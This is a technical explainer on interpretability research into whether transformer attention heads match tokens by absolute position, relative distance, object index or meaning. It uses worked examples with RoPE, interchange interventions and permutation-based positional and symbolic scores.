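# Testing whether attention heads match tokens by position, by meaning or by object index

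## How an attention head chooses where to look

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all of today's large language models. It moves information between words in a text, and at each word it computes how much to take from every word before it. Even small models have many heads, with 512 in Llama-3.2-1B and 1,024 in Mistral-7B. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, can read off exactly how much weight a head puts on each word, but finding out why is much harder. The head may respond to where a word stands in the text, to what the word means, or to its object index, which is its place among the items of a list (first, second, third).

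### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the prompt "Ann loves ale. Joe loves jam. Pete loves pie. What does Joe love?" has seventeen tokens, with "jam" at position 7 and the question mark at position 17.

The model looks up a vector for each token, its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention heads move information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes the vector at each token separately. Both parts add their output to the token's running vector, which is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into a probability for every possible next token, and a competent model gives "jam"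 a high probability.

Models that generate text also have a causal mask, which lets a head at one token use information only from that token and earlier ones. In our prompt, the residual stream at "jam" can therefore contain information about Joe, but the stream at the first "Joe" can't contain information about jam. The twelve tokens of the list also can't contain information about the question, because it comes later. If a head at the question mark attends to "jam" when the question is about Joe and to "pie" when it is about Pete, the difference must come from the query at the question mark.

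### One head, step by step

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and gave the attention formula that models still use. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at token $i$ when it enters the layer. The head multiplies it by three matrices, fixed once training is over, to get three shorter vectors:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

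These are the query, the key and the value. To decide how much token $i$ takes from an earlier token $j$, the head computes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$ and divides by the square root of $d$, the number of dimensions in each:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The result is the attention score, which many papers call the attention logit. The division keeps the scores in a workable range. As Vaswani and colleagues point out, if the components of the query and key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, so in a head with 64 dimensions it would typically stray about 8 from zero. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values:

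$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(a_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(a_{im})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The limit $m \le i$ is the causal mask. The software applies it by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes that token's weight zero. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ make up the head's attention pattern. A final matrix maps $o_i$ back to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds the result to the stream at token $i$.

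Suppose a head has only two dimensions, the query at the question mark is (2, 1), and only three keys are in play.

| Token | Key | Dot product | Score | Exponential of score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ale | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.11 | 0.10 |
| jam | (2, 1) | 5 | 3.54 | 34.31 | 0.85 |
| pie | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.05 |

The dot product for "jam" is two and a half times that for "ale", but its weight is more than eight times as large, because the softmax exaggerates differences. If the values are (1, 0) for "ale", (0, 1) for "jam" and (1, 1) for "pie", the head's output is about (0.15, 0.90), which is mostly the value of "jam". Keys and values come from different matrices, so a head can match on one kind of information and move another. For example, the key at "jam" might match because it contains information about Joe, while the value contains the word "jam".

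The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all three scores would not change them. Raising one score lowers the weights of the other tokens, even though their keys have not changed. Because the weights must add up to one, they are still distributed among the tokens when a head finds no good match, and often go to the marker that opens the text. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) studied such "attention sinks" in three models and found that the positions with the most attention held no readable information about the topic of the text. A large weight alone is therefore poor evidence that a token matters to the answer.

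### How position enters the score

The score formula has no term for position, so two given vectors get the same score wherever their tokens are in the sequence. Designers therefore have to supply position separately.

The older way is to add a vector for each position to the embedding of the token that stands there. Vaswani and colleagues used fixed sine and cosine waves and found that learned position vectors gave nearly identical results; GPT-style models afterwards adopted the learned kind, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) recounts. With $e$ for the word's vector and $p$ for the position's, the unscaled score in the first layer is

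$$\big(W_Q(e_i + p_i)\big) \cdot \big(W_K(e_j + p_j)\big)$$

which multiplies out into four terms: word against word, word against position, position against word, and position against position. Training decides how large each term is. Already in the first layer, then, a single score can mix position with meaning.

Most recent models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed. RoPE leaves the embeddings alone. Inside each head it rotates the query and the key by an angle proportional to the token's position, and only then takes the dot product. In two dimensions, let $R_i$ be the rotation by an angle $i\theta$. Rotating back by $i$ steps and forward by $j$ steps is the same as rotating by $j - i$ steps, so

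$$(R_i q_i) \cdot (R_j k_j) = q_i^\top R_i^\top R_j k_j = q_i^\top R_{j-i} k_j$$

The dot product now depends on the tokens' positions only through the distance between them. If the query and key are both (1, 0) and $\theta$ is one radian, the dot product is the cosine of the distance, which is 1 at distance zero, 0.54 at one token, −0.42 at two and −0.99 at three. Tokens 7 and 17 give the same result as tokens 107 and 117. A real head splits its dimensions into many such pairs, each rotating at its own speed, and adds up their contributions.

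In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) showed that RoPE favors nearby tokens only under special conditions. Su and colleagues had listed weakening with distance among RoPE's properties. Barbero and colleagues found that attention scores weakened with distance when every query and key was the same constant vector, but not when the vectors were random. They also proved that for any query and any chosen distance, some key makes attention peak at exactly that distance. A head can therefore use RoPE to attend to the previous token or to one much further back.

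Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, write the score as $L(x_i, i, x_j, j)$, a function of the two tokens' vectors and positions. This notation is useful partly because it separates the positions that the architecture supplies from the vectors, while leaving open whether the vectors also contain positional information.

### Positional facts that later layers compute

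After the first layer, the vectors entering a head contain the output of earlier heads as well as the token embeddings. For example, if an early head gives every token the same score, and one coordinate of the value is 1 at the first token of the text and 0 everywhere else, then the head's output in that coordinate at token $n$ is $1/n$. This is 0.14 at "jam" and 0.06 at the question mark. From then on, the residual stream contains the absolute position, whatever position encoding the model uses.

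Causal language models can learn position information without a position encoding. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained models with no position encoding. At 1.3 billion parameters, one reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 13.10, against 13.05 for a model with learned position vectors. They conjectured that the causal mask lets the model estimate how many tokens precede each one. A test on models without the mask supports this, since leaving out the position encoding raised their perplexity from about 4 to 147. Training may not be necessary, because *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models Without Positional Embeddings* (2023) reports that position can be recovered from a causal model with random weights, and more accurately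 as layers are added.

Attention scores can still depend on absolute position in models that use RoPE. Ruscio and colleagues fitted each head's scores with a separate free parameter for every distance, then added the absolute positions of the two tokens and measured how much more of the variance the fit explained. The largest gain for any head was 5 percent of the variance in Llama-3.2-1B, 11 percent in Qwen-2.5-3B and 24 percent in Mistral-7B. They attribute the effect to the softmax sum, which has more terms at later tokens, and to earlier layers, which write position-dependent content into the residual stream. Between 9 and 35 percent of the effect remained when they removed the causal mask, and they assign that part to the residual stream. The exact split is open to doubt because the paper defines its measure on scores before the softmax, which a head's own softmax sum cannot have affected.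 The location of the effect matters more to an experimenter, because it was concentrated in the first five tokens and small after the first 25, and many test prompts are hardly longer than that.

Layers can pass on other counts in the same way. An early layer could count the list items so far and write that count into the residual stream as an object index, and a later head could match on it without using RoPE.

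### Decoding information and showing that the model uses it

Researchers often train a probe to find out what a residual stream contains. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from the model's activations while the model stays frozen. Haviv and colleagues trained one to predict which of 1,024 positions a token occupied. By the middle layers of their model without position encoding, the probe did about as well as one trained on the model with learned position vectors.

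A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form the probe can extract, but not that the model uses it. If a head's key matrix $W_K$ maps the direction that carries position to zero, the head's keys contain no information about position, yet a probe on the residual stream will still score perfectly. Haviv and colleagues therefore tested separately whether the model uses position. They picked a token at random, shuffled everything before it, and found that the average prediction loss at that token rose from about 4 to about 11. This shows that the model depends on word order. It is weaker evidence that the model depends on the absolute positions the probe had found, because shuffling also breaks up every phrase and changes the distances between tokens.

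A more targeted test changes one piece of the model's internal state and leaves the text alone. The standard method, interchange intervention or patching, uses an original prompt and a second prompt, which *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) calls the counterfactual. Other papers call the two prompts "base" and "source", respectively. Here the original is our prompt about Joe, and the counterfactual has the same list but ends with "What does Pete love?"

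1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and save one activation, for instance the residual stream at the last token after some chosen layer.
2. Run the model on the original prompt as far as the same place.
3. Overwrite the activation there with the saved one and let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. Compare the answer with the one that the hypothesis predicts.

If the answer changes from "jam" to "pie", the patched vector contained information that determines which food the model names. What a patch can show depends on the layer. Before the first layer, the vector at the question mark is the same in both prompts, so patching it has no effect. Near the last layer, the vector may already contain the answer, and patching then only copies that answer. In the two-billion-parameter model gemma-2-2b-it, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the information used for retrieval at the last token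 in layers 16 to 18.

To get a prediction for step 4, the experimenter writes the hypothesis as a small program with a named variable, such as "the person asked about", and makes the same swap in that variable. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the theory behind comparing the program with the network. If their outputs differ after even one swap, the network does not implement the program exactly. Few hypotheses meet this standard, so papers report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the proportion of swaps after which the program and the network give the same output.

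This is a harder test than checking whether the answers are right. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that is correct on all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs. The hypothesis about how it works has two internal variables, and each can be swapped between 16 ordered pairs of inputs, giving 32 interventions. The network and the hypothesis give different outputs on six of them, so the accuracy is 26 out of 32, or 81.25 percent.

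The meaning of a high score depends on the prompts that produced it. In the swap from Joe to Pete, the vector might have contained Pete's name, "third item", or the word "pie". All three predict the answer "pie", so each would score 100 percent on prompts built this way.

### One pattern, several explanations

The same ambiguity affects the attention pattern. Suppose a head at the question mark of the original prompt puts most of its weight on "jam". That token is ten places back, it is the second food in the list, it is paired with Joe, and an earlier layer may already have marked it as the answer. A match on any one or more of these properties would produce the pattern.

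The dot product is a single number, so it hides how the two tokens interact, as Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. In the worked example, the query (2, 1) and the key (2, 1) gave 5, with 4 from the first coordinate and 1 from the second. A key of (1, 3) would also have given 5, with 2 from the first and 3 from the second. If the first coordinate stood for place in the list and the second for the person's name, a head with the first key would be matching mainly on order and a head with the second key mainly on the name, but their attention patterns would be identical.

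## The rival hypotheses and what each predicts

A hypothesis about why a head at the question mark attends to "jam" must specify what the query shares with the key at "jam". It then predicts where the head will attend when the prompt changes. There are seven main candidates for the original prompt, in which "jam" is token 7 and the question mark is token 17.

### What the query and key could match on

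If the head matches on absolute token position, a query that encodes position 7 makes it attend to the seventh token, whatever word is there. RoPE encodes only the distances between tokens, so in a RoPE model the head has to get absolute position from what earlier layers wrote into the residual stream.

If the head matches on relative distance, it attends to the token ten places before the current one. The query and key vectors don't need to contain positional information before RoPE is applied, because RoPE rotates each according to its token's position, and their dot product can then peak when the tokens are ten places apart.

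If the head matches on object index, the query contains "second", and so does the key at "jam", because earlier layers have counted the items. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) calls the object index the order of mention and defines it for facts, so the second fact has index 2 however many tokens come before it. In our prompt, "jam" is the second food and belongs to the second sentence and the second fact, so the prompt can't show which of these the model counts.

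A lexical match uses the exact word. The query contains "Joe", which can come from the question, and the head attends to the food whose key also contains "Joe". An earlier head can copy the name into that key because "Joe" comes before "jam" in the list.

A semantic match uses meaning that a word shares with other words. A query that contains only the category "food" fits "ale", "jam" and "pie" equally well, so a category match can explain why a head attends to foods rather than names and periods, but not why it attends to "jam" rather than "ale" or "pie". A semantic match can be narrower, as when a query containing "Joe" also fits "Joseph". To distinguish this from a lexical match, an experimenter can replace "Joe" in the list with "Joseph" and see whether the head still attends to "jam". The result may be a matter of degree, since related words often have similar vectors.

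*How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that models give each name and its attribute a common label, the binding ID. The model adds one vector for the ID to its representation of the name and another to its representation of the food. To answer a question, it finds the food with the same ID as the person, so the key at "jam" does not need to contain "Joe". In this account, the first pair gets the first ID, the second pair gets the second, and so on, but the vectors need not encode that order. They could be arbitrary, as long as they mark Joe and "jam" as one pair and Pete and "pie" as another.

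Feng and Steinhardt claim that the word and its ID are the only information at these tokens that affects the answer, which conflicts with lexical matching. But they report an exception in a multiple-choice task. The prompt gave the options "Positive" and "Negative" a letter each and then showed a movie review. The researchers ran a second prompt with the letters swapped and copied its activations into the first, but only at the end of each option's line, where both prompts had the same text. This almost completely switched the model's answers. The binding-ID hypothesis predicts no change, because each option had the same wording and position in both prompts. Feng and Steinhardt conclude that the model had stored the letter at the option itself, which they call direct binding. Lexical matching also requires the model to store one word at the other, in this case "Joe" at "jam".

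The last candidate is the reflexive pointer. Here an earlier layer has already identified the answer, the query contains a signal for "jam" itself, and the head uses it to find that word in the list. This may seem a roundabout way to retrieve a word, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the causal mask sometimes makes it necessary. Suppose the question is "Who loves jam?" The answer, "Joe", comes before "jam" in the list, so the key at "Joe" can't contain "jam" and a lexical match is impossible. They propose that the model gets around this in three steps:

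1. A head copies a pointer to "Joe" forward to "jam" in the list.
2. The "jam" in the question picks up the pointer from the "jam" in the list and passes it on to the last token.
3. A head at the last token uses the pointer to find "Joe".

The pointer retrieves nothing if the word it points to is missing from the context, whereas a model whose residual stream already contains the answer can produce it without finding the word in the list.

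### Different meanings of "positional"

Researchers use "positional" for more than one of these hypotheses. The positional mechanism of Gur-Arieh and colleagues matches by object index. The model stores the index of the group that contains the person in the question, then retrieves the food from the group with that index. The definition doesn't depend on the number of tokens.

Urrutia and colleagues mean the slot in the sequence. Hold the query fixed and write $s(k, j)$ for the score that the vector from token $k$ gets when it stands in slot $j$. A head acts positionally if

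$$s(k, j) = s(m, j)$$

for any two earlier tokens $k$ and $m$, so that a slot keeps its score whichever vector is in it. A head acts symbolically if

$$s(k, j) = s(k, m)$$

for any two earlier slots $j$ and $m$, so that a vector keeps its score whichever slot it is in. "Symbolic" therefore covers anything that a key vector contains, including exact words, categories and binding IDs.

Urrutia and colleagues' definition of a symbolic head also covers matching by an object index that an earlier layer has written into the vectors. Suppose a head has a fixed query that contains "second". If an experimenter swaps the vectors at "jam" and "pie" just before they enter the head, the index moves with its vector, and so does the high score. The head is therefore symbolic by that definition, although it matches on what Gur-Arieh and colleagues call position. If the experimenter instead swaps the two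 sentences and runs the model again, the earlier layers assign the indices again. "Pie" is now second, so the high score stays at token 7, as it would for a head that matches on slots.

The term "absolute" causes similar confusion. Zhou uses "absolute distance" for the number of tokens between a fact and the question, which is a relative distance in this report's terms.

### Predictions for six edits

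The predictions are clearest when the query is frozen. The experimenter saves the head's query at the question mark in the original run, runs the model on an edited prompt, and replaces the new query with the saved one. The keys come from the edited prompt, so only they have changed.

In a RoPE model, the experimenter should save the query before the model rotates it. Suppose an edit adds four tokens and moves the question mark from position 17 to 21. The model then rotates the saved query for position 21, so a head that attends ten tokens back attends to token 11, as expected. A query saved after rotation would keep the angle for position 17. Its score with token $j$ would depend on $j - 17$, so the head would attend to token 7 and appear to match by absolute position instead of relative distance.

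The filler in the table is "This is known." and the new fact is "Tim loves tea." Each adds four tokens. Filler should contain no names or foods, because they might count toward an object index. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote 1,000 sentences of this kind for their tests. A replacement word should have as many tokens as the word it replaces, or every later token will change position. Several hypotheses also fit other tokens in the same fact (the name "Joe" belongs to the second fact too), so the table compares only the last word of each sentence in the list and filler.

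| Match on | Swap facts 2 and 3 | Filler after fact 1 | Filler after fact 3 | New fact at start | "Joe" in list becomes "Max" | "jam" becomes "cod" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute position (token 7) | pie | known | jam | ale | jam | cod |
| Relative distance (10 back) | pie | jam | pie | jam | jam | cod |
| Object index (second) | pie | jam | jam | ale | jam | cod |
| Binding ID, assigned in order | pie | jam | jam | ale | jam | cod |
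| Lexical identity ("Joe") | jam | jam | jam | jam | no match | cod |
| Semantic category ("food") | all foods | all foods | all foods | all foods | all foods | all foods |
| Reflexive pointer ("jam") | jam | jam | jam | jam | jam | no match |

"No match" means that no food gets more attention than the others. The head still attends, since its weights have to add up to one.

No single edit is enough to show how the head matches tokens. If the head still attends to "jam" after "Max" replaces "Joe", the match isn't purely lexical, but five other hypotheses in the table predict "jam". Together, the edits distinguish every pair of hypotheses except object index and binding ID. These two have the same predictions because the table assumes that the model assigns binding IDs afresh, in order, each time it reads a prompt. Changing the text can't separate such an ID from an index, so the experimenter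 has to change the activations. Feng and Steinhardt did this by replacing the activations at one token in the list while keeping those at later tokens fixed. If the model had recomputed the later activations, it could have changed the binding information there too.

### What goes wrong when the query is recomputed

The easiest version of the swap test is to exchange the second and third facts, run the model as usual and see where the head attends. This test can't distinguish matching by index from matching by name. The question is still about Joe, whose fact is now third. If the head matches by name, it attends to Joe's food, "jam". If it matches by index, the earlier layers put "third" into the new query, and the head attends to the third food, which is also "jam".

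Binding IDs and reflexive pointers also predict "jam" here. So does absolute position, if earlier layers compute that Joe's food is now at token 11. A head would attend to "pie" only if its query always pointed to token 7, or to the token ten places back, regardless of the question. A frozen query still carries the index "second", so matching by index predicts "pie" and matching by name predicts "jam".

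Zhou's measurements show that models do update the question's representation in this way. In one experiment the model read two facts, such as "Ruby eats the tuna" and "Simon eats the guava", and answered a question about one of the two people. Zhou recorded how the residual stream at the last token changed when the question switched from the first person to the second. If the residual stream represents the question by the place of its fact, it is roughly

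$$h = c + a_p$$

where $c$ depends on the context and $a_p$ on the place $p$ of the fact in question. Switching from Ruby to Simon then changes it by $a_2 - a_1$. With the two sentences in reverse order, the same switch changes it by $a_1 - a_2$, which is the exact opposite. If the residual stream represented the question by name, the change would be the same in both orders.

The two changes pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.93 in Qwen2.5-7B, −0.82 in Gemma-3-4B and −0.85 in Llama-3.1-8B (−1 would be exactly opposite). In OLMo-2-7B, the cosine was +0.98 after 5 billion tokens of training, as matching by name predicts, but had fallen to −0.61 by 42 billion. These figures describe the residual stream from which later heads compute their queries, so they don't show what any particular head matches on.

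Recomputing the query also undermines the replacement tests. If "Max" replaces "Joe" in the list while the question still asks about Joe, no fact in the list answers it. The earlier layers have no correct index, ID or pointer to put into the query, so a failure to attend to "jam" is no longer evidence for a lexical match. If "cod" replaces "jam", the earlier layers can produce a pointer to "cod", so the pointer hypothesis makes the same prediction as the others.

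### Why equal-length facts hide the object index

Even with the query frozen, absolute position, relative distance and object index all predict "pie" after the swap, as the table shows. Every fact in our prompt has four tokens, so the food in fact $k$ is at token $4k - 1$, which is $18 - 4k$ tokens before the question mark. Any one of object index, position and distance therefore gives the other two. Swapping facts of equal length doesn't change this relation, so it cannot separate token position from object index. Zhou makes the same point about distance from the question.

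Adding filler changes a word's position without changing its index. Filler after the first fact moves "jam" to token 11 but leaves it second in the list, so a head that matches by absolute position attends to token 7, which is now "known", while a head that matches by index still attends to "jam". Because "known" is not a food, the position match may be hard to see if the head also favors foods or if the experimenter records only the weights on foods. Putting the filler before the first fact avoids this problem, because token 7 is then "ale".

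A second filler sentence between the list and the question separates relative distance as well:

"This is known. Ann loves ale. Joe loves jam. Pete loves pie. This is known. What does Joe love?"

The question mark is now token 25. With the query frozen, absolute position predicts "ale" at token 7, relative distance predicts "pie" at token 15, and object index predicts "jam" at token 11. Matching by name also predicts "jam", so the experimenter still needs the swap to tell matching by index from matching by name.

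Filler is also a useful control for adding a fact at the start. Adding "Tim loves tea." changes both the number of facts and the number of tokens, so position and index both predict "ale". Filler of the same length changes only the number of tokens, so position still predicts "ale", but index predicts "jam" again. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a similar control for list length. They padded shorter lists with filler to the length of a 20-fact list, so that they could vary the number of facts while keeping the text the same length.

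### Three kinds of hybrid

A head may use more than one kind of information, and "hybrid" can mean several things. The head may add up separate matches, or it may respond only when two features occur together. It may also be that different heads, or the same head on different inputs, use different features.

Suppose in the original prompt "jam" has a score of 6 and the other two foods have a score of 0, so "jam" gets more than 99 percent of the weight on foods. The table shows the weights after the second and third facts swap places, with the query frozen. The first row shows a head in which the index and the name each add 3 to the score. The second row shows a head that gives a score of 6 only to a food that is both second and Joe's. The last row averages the weights of two heads, one of which gives 6 for the index and the other 6 for the name.

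| Hybrid | ale | pie | jam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum in one head | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Both features needed | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Average of two heads | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If one head matches by index and another by name, their average looks almost the same as a single head that adds the two matches. So does the average of a head that uses the index on half of the prompts and the name on the other half. An experimenter therefore has to examine each head on each prompt before averaging. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the mix of mechanisms depends on the fact's place in the list, but they patched the whole residual stream at the last token, which supplies the queries of many heads, so their results don't show whether any single head combines the features.

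The weights can also make a head that adds its matches look like one that needs both features to match. Suppose the marker that opens the text always has a score of 5. In the original prompt, the head gives "jam" a weight of 0.73. After the swap, "pie" and "jam" get only 0.11 each and most of the rest goes to the marker, so the head seems to match neither word.

Comparing the scores before the softmax avoids this problem. If the head adds its matches, the leads of "pie" and "jam" over "ale" after the swap should add up to the lead of "jam" over "ale" in the original prompt. In the example, 3 + 3 = 6. If the head needs both features, the original lead is still 6, but both leads after the swap are 0. Words can also affect the score on their own, so the experimenter should rotate the names and foods, check that the pattern holds on individual prompts, and then average the leads.

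A head that responds only when both features are present depends on earlier layers. Its score is a dot product, so if the key contains "second" and "Joe" as separate components, a fixed query can only add their contributions. Earlier layers must supply a further component that is present in the key only when both features are.

A task may require both positional and symbolic information even if the head only adds them up. Urrutia and colleagues devised a task in which a symbol appears at least twice, with different numbers attached, and the model has to return the last pair that contains it. They proved that a simple one-layer model can't solve this with a purely positional or purely symbolic head, but that one head with two RoPE angles is enough, even if one of the angles is zero. The dimensions with angle zero never rotate, so their part of the score ignores distance. The other part depends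 on distance, and the head's score is the sum of the two.

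## Reordering the input and measuring whether attention follows

The easiest way to narrow down these hypotheses is to swap two blocks of the prompt, such as the second and third facts, and see whether a head's attention stays in the same place or moves with the words. This test needs only the attention weights before and after each swap, so one set of runs covers every head in the model. Urrutia and colleagues used it to give each head a positional score and a symbolic score.

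### Invariant and equivariant scores

Their definitions of positional and symbolic behavior cover every possible rearrangement of the tokens before the query token $i$, not just swaps of two. Write $\pi$ for such a rearrangement, or permutation, and $s(k, j)$, as before, for the score that token $k$'s vector gets in slot $j$. A head acts positionally on an input if, for every $\pi$ and every earlier slot $j$,

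$$s(\pi(j), j) = s(j, j)$$

Such scores are invariant, which means that they stay with the slots. A head acts symbolically if

$$s(j, \pi(j)) = s(j, j)$$

These scores are equivariant, which means that they move with the vectors.

Both conditions apply to one head, one input and one query token, so the same head can act positionally on one prompt and symbolically on another. If all the earlier tokens have the same key before rotation, any RoPE head acts positionally, because swapping identical keys changes nothing. A prompt with very repetitive wording may therefore make heads look more positional than they are on ordinary text. A head without a position encoding acts symbolically on every input, even if the vectors it receives contain position information from earlier layers.

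### Why a focused head can't be both

Suppose there are only two earlier tokens, and in the original order the first gets a score of 3 and the second a score of 0. The table shows how three heads would score each vector in each slot.

| Head | Vector 1 in slot 1 | Vector 2 in slot 1 | Vector 1 in slot 2 | Vector 2 in slot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Symbolic | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
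| Half of each | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

We can get from the first column of scores to the last by changing the vector and then the slot. Changing the vector doesn't affect the score in a positional head, and changing the slot doesn't affect it in a symbolic head. If a head were both positional and symbolic, neither change would affect the score, so the two tokens must have started with the same score. The same argument works for any pair of earlier tokens, so such a head spreads its attention evenly over all of them, although the query token's own score may differ.

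Urrutia and colleagues call this the exclusion principle and prove a version for heads that meet the conditions only roughly. Let $\lambda$ be the original scores of the earlier tokens. Let $P$ be the average squared change in a slot's score when a random permutation puts a vector there, and $S$ the average squared change in a vector's score when the permutation assigns it a slot. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\lambda) \le P + S$$

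In the example, the variance is 2.25. For the positional head, $P$ is 0. Swapping the two tokens changes each vector's score by 3, and half of the permutations are swaps, so $S$ is 4.5. For the head that uses half of each, $P$ and $S$ are both 1.125, which add up to the variance. If a head has a clear preference among the tokens, $P$ and $S$ can't both be small, but the variance can be divided between them in any proportion.

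### Computing the two scores by hand

Heads in real models rarely meet either condition exactly, so the two scores measure how close a head comes. Both use attention weights rather than pre-softmax logits.

1. Divide the prompt into blocks, such as one fact per block, and average the head's attention weights over the tokens of each block. Call the averages for two of the blocks $d_1$ and $d_2$.
2. Swap the two blocks and compute the averages at the same two places, $d'_1$ and $d'_2$.
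3. For the positional score, take the cosine between $(d'_1, d'_2)$ and $(d_1, d_2)$.
4. For the symbolic score, take the cosine between $(d'_1, d'_2)$ and $(d_2, d_1)$.

The cosine is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. Suppose the averages are 0.6 and 0.1 before the swap and 0.1 and 0.6 after it. Both vectors have length $\sqrt{0.37}$, so the divisor is 0.37. For the positional score, the dot product is $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.12$, so the score is $0.12 / 0.37 = 0.32$. For the symbolic score, the dot product is 0.37, so the score is 1. If the averages after the swap are 0.35 and 0.35, both dot products are 0.245 and both scores are 0.81.

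| Averages before | Averages after | Positional score | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.1 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 0.6, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 0.6, 0.1 | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.3, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 0.6, 0.1 | 0.06, 0.01 | 1 | 0.32 |

Attention followed the words perfectly in both the second and fourth rows, but the positional score is 0.32 in the second and 0.92 in the fourth because the head in the fourth row had only a weak preference to begin with. The lower of a head's two scores therefore depends on how focused the head is as well as on what it matches.

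Two high scores do not necessarily mean uniform attention either. In the third row, the head gave the first block six times as much attention as the second before the swap. A head that adds a slot match to a name match would produce this result, as would one that requires both features at once. The exclusion principle doesn't apply directly to such readings because it requires small $P$ and $S$, not high cosines.

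In the last row, the two blocks have lost nine tenths of their attention, perhaps to the marker that opens the text, but the positional score is still 1 because a cosine ignores the lengths of the vectors. The raw weights are therefore worth keeping next to the scores.

### Combining many swaps

A prompt with nine blocks allows 36 different swaps, and most of them involve blocks that the head hardly attends to. Swapping two such blocks gives close to 1 on both scores and reveals nothing. Urrutia and colleagues therefore take a weighted average, in which the weight of each swap comes from a softmax over

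$$\frac{|d_i - d_j|}{\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. A low temperature concentrates the average on swaps between blocks with very different attention. They give no value for $\tau$, and the choice matters a great deal. Take a purely symbolic head that gives one single-token block a weight of 0.6 and eight others 0.05 each. Eight swaps involve the favored block, and each has a positional score of 0.17. The other 28 have a positional score of 1. With $\tau = 1$ the head's overall positional score is 0.72, and with $\tau = 0.1$ it is 0.18. Its symbolic score is 1 either way. Positional scores from two experiments are comparable only if both used the same temperature and similar blocks.

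The blocks should also have the same number of tokens. Suppose the first block has four tokens and the second has six, and the head always attends to token 5, the first token of the second block. After the swap, the six-token block comes first and still contains token 5. The procedure moves the block boundaries to fit the new order, so the head's attention appears to have followed the six-token block, and a purely positional head gets a symbolic score close to 1. Names and colors often differ in token count, so an experimenter should check the counts before running the swaps.

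### What the head's query contains after the swap

The definitions keep the query fixed, but the experimenter can carry out the swap by exchanging the vectors just before they enter the head or by reordering the prompt and running the model again. Reordering the prompt makes the earlier layers recompute the query unless the experimenter freezes it, and a recomputed query can hide a match on the object index. The table gives the verdict when the facts are of equal length and the question is about one of the swapped facts.

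| Head matches on | Vectors swapped at the head's input | Prompt reordered, query frozen | Prompt reordered, query recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance | Positional | Positional | Positional |
| Object index | Symbolic | Positional | Symbolic |
| Name | Symbolic | Symbolic | Symbolic |

Urrutia and colleagues do not state which procedure they used. They define a head's input as the output of the previous layer on a fixed prompt, which fits the first column of verdicts. But in describing their experiments, they generate "alternative inputs" by exchanging facts, which could mean running the model again on a reordered prompt, as in the last column. Either way, the verdicts are the same, and a head that matches on object index counts as symbolic. We therefore can't use a high symbolic score in their results to tell whether a head matches by index or by name, which only the procedure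 in the middle column could show.

### Results on Gemma-2-2B

Urrutia and colleagues applied the scores to gemma-2-2b-it, which has 26 layers with 8 heads each. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had located retrieval in layers 16 to 18 of this model. The prompt listed 256 facts such as "Alice likes the color Red", asked for one person's color, and ended with the beginning of the answer, "Alice likes the color". This ending makes the task easier for a head that attends by matching an earlier copy of the same phrase, and such a head would score as symbolic.

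The researchers treated each fact as a block and chose nine evenly spaced blocks to swap and ask questions about. The number of swaps is unclear, because they describe exchanging every pair of the nine but count only nine permutations per question.

Heads in early layers tended to have high positional scores, while heads in late layers tended to be more symbolic. This trend fits the idea that early heads gather information from nearby tokens and later heads use that information. Later heads may still depend on order, because the gathered information can include a count of the facts.

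The two scores were negatively correlated across heads. Urrutia and colleagues regard this as strong support for the exclusion principle, but the principle is a theorem, so it holds for these heads regardless of the data. The correlation is also partly a result of the geometry. The positional score compares the new averages with $(d_1, d_2)$, and the symbolic score compares them with the mirror image of $(d_1, d_2)$. If the new averages lie between those two directions, moving them closer to one moves them away from the other.

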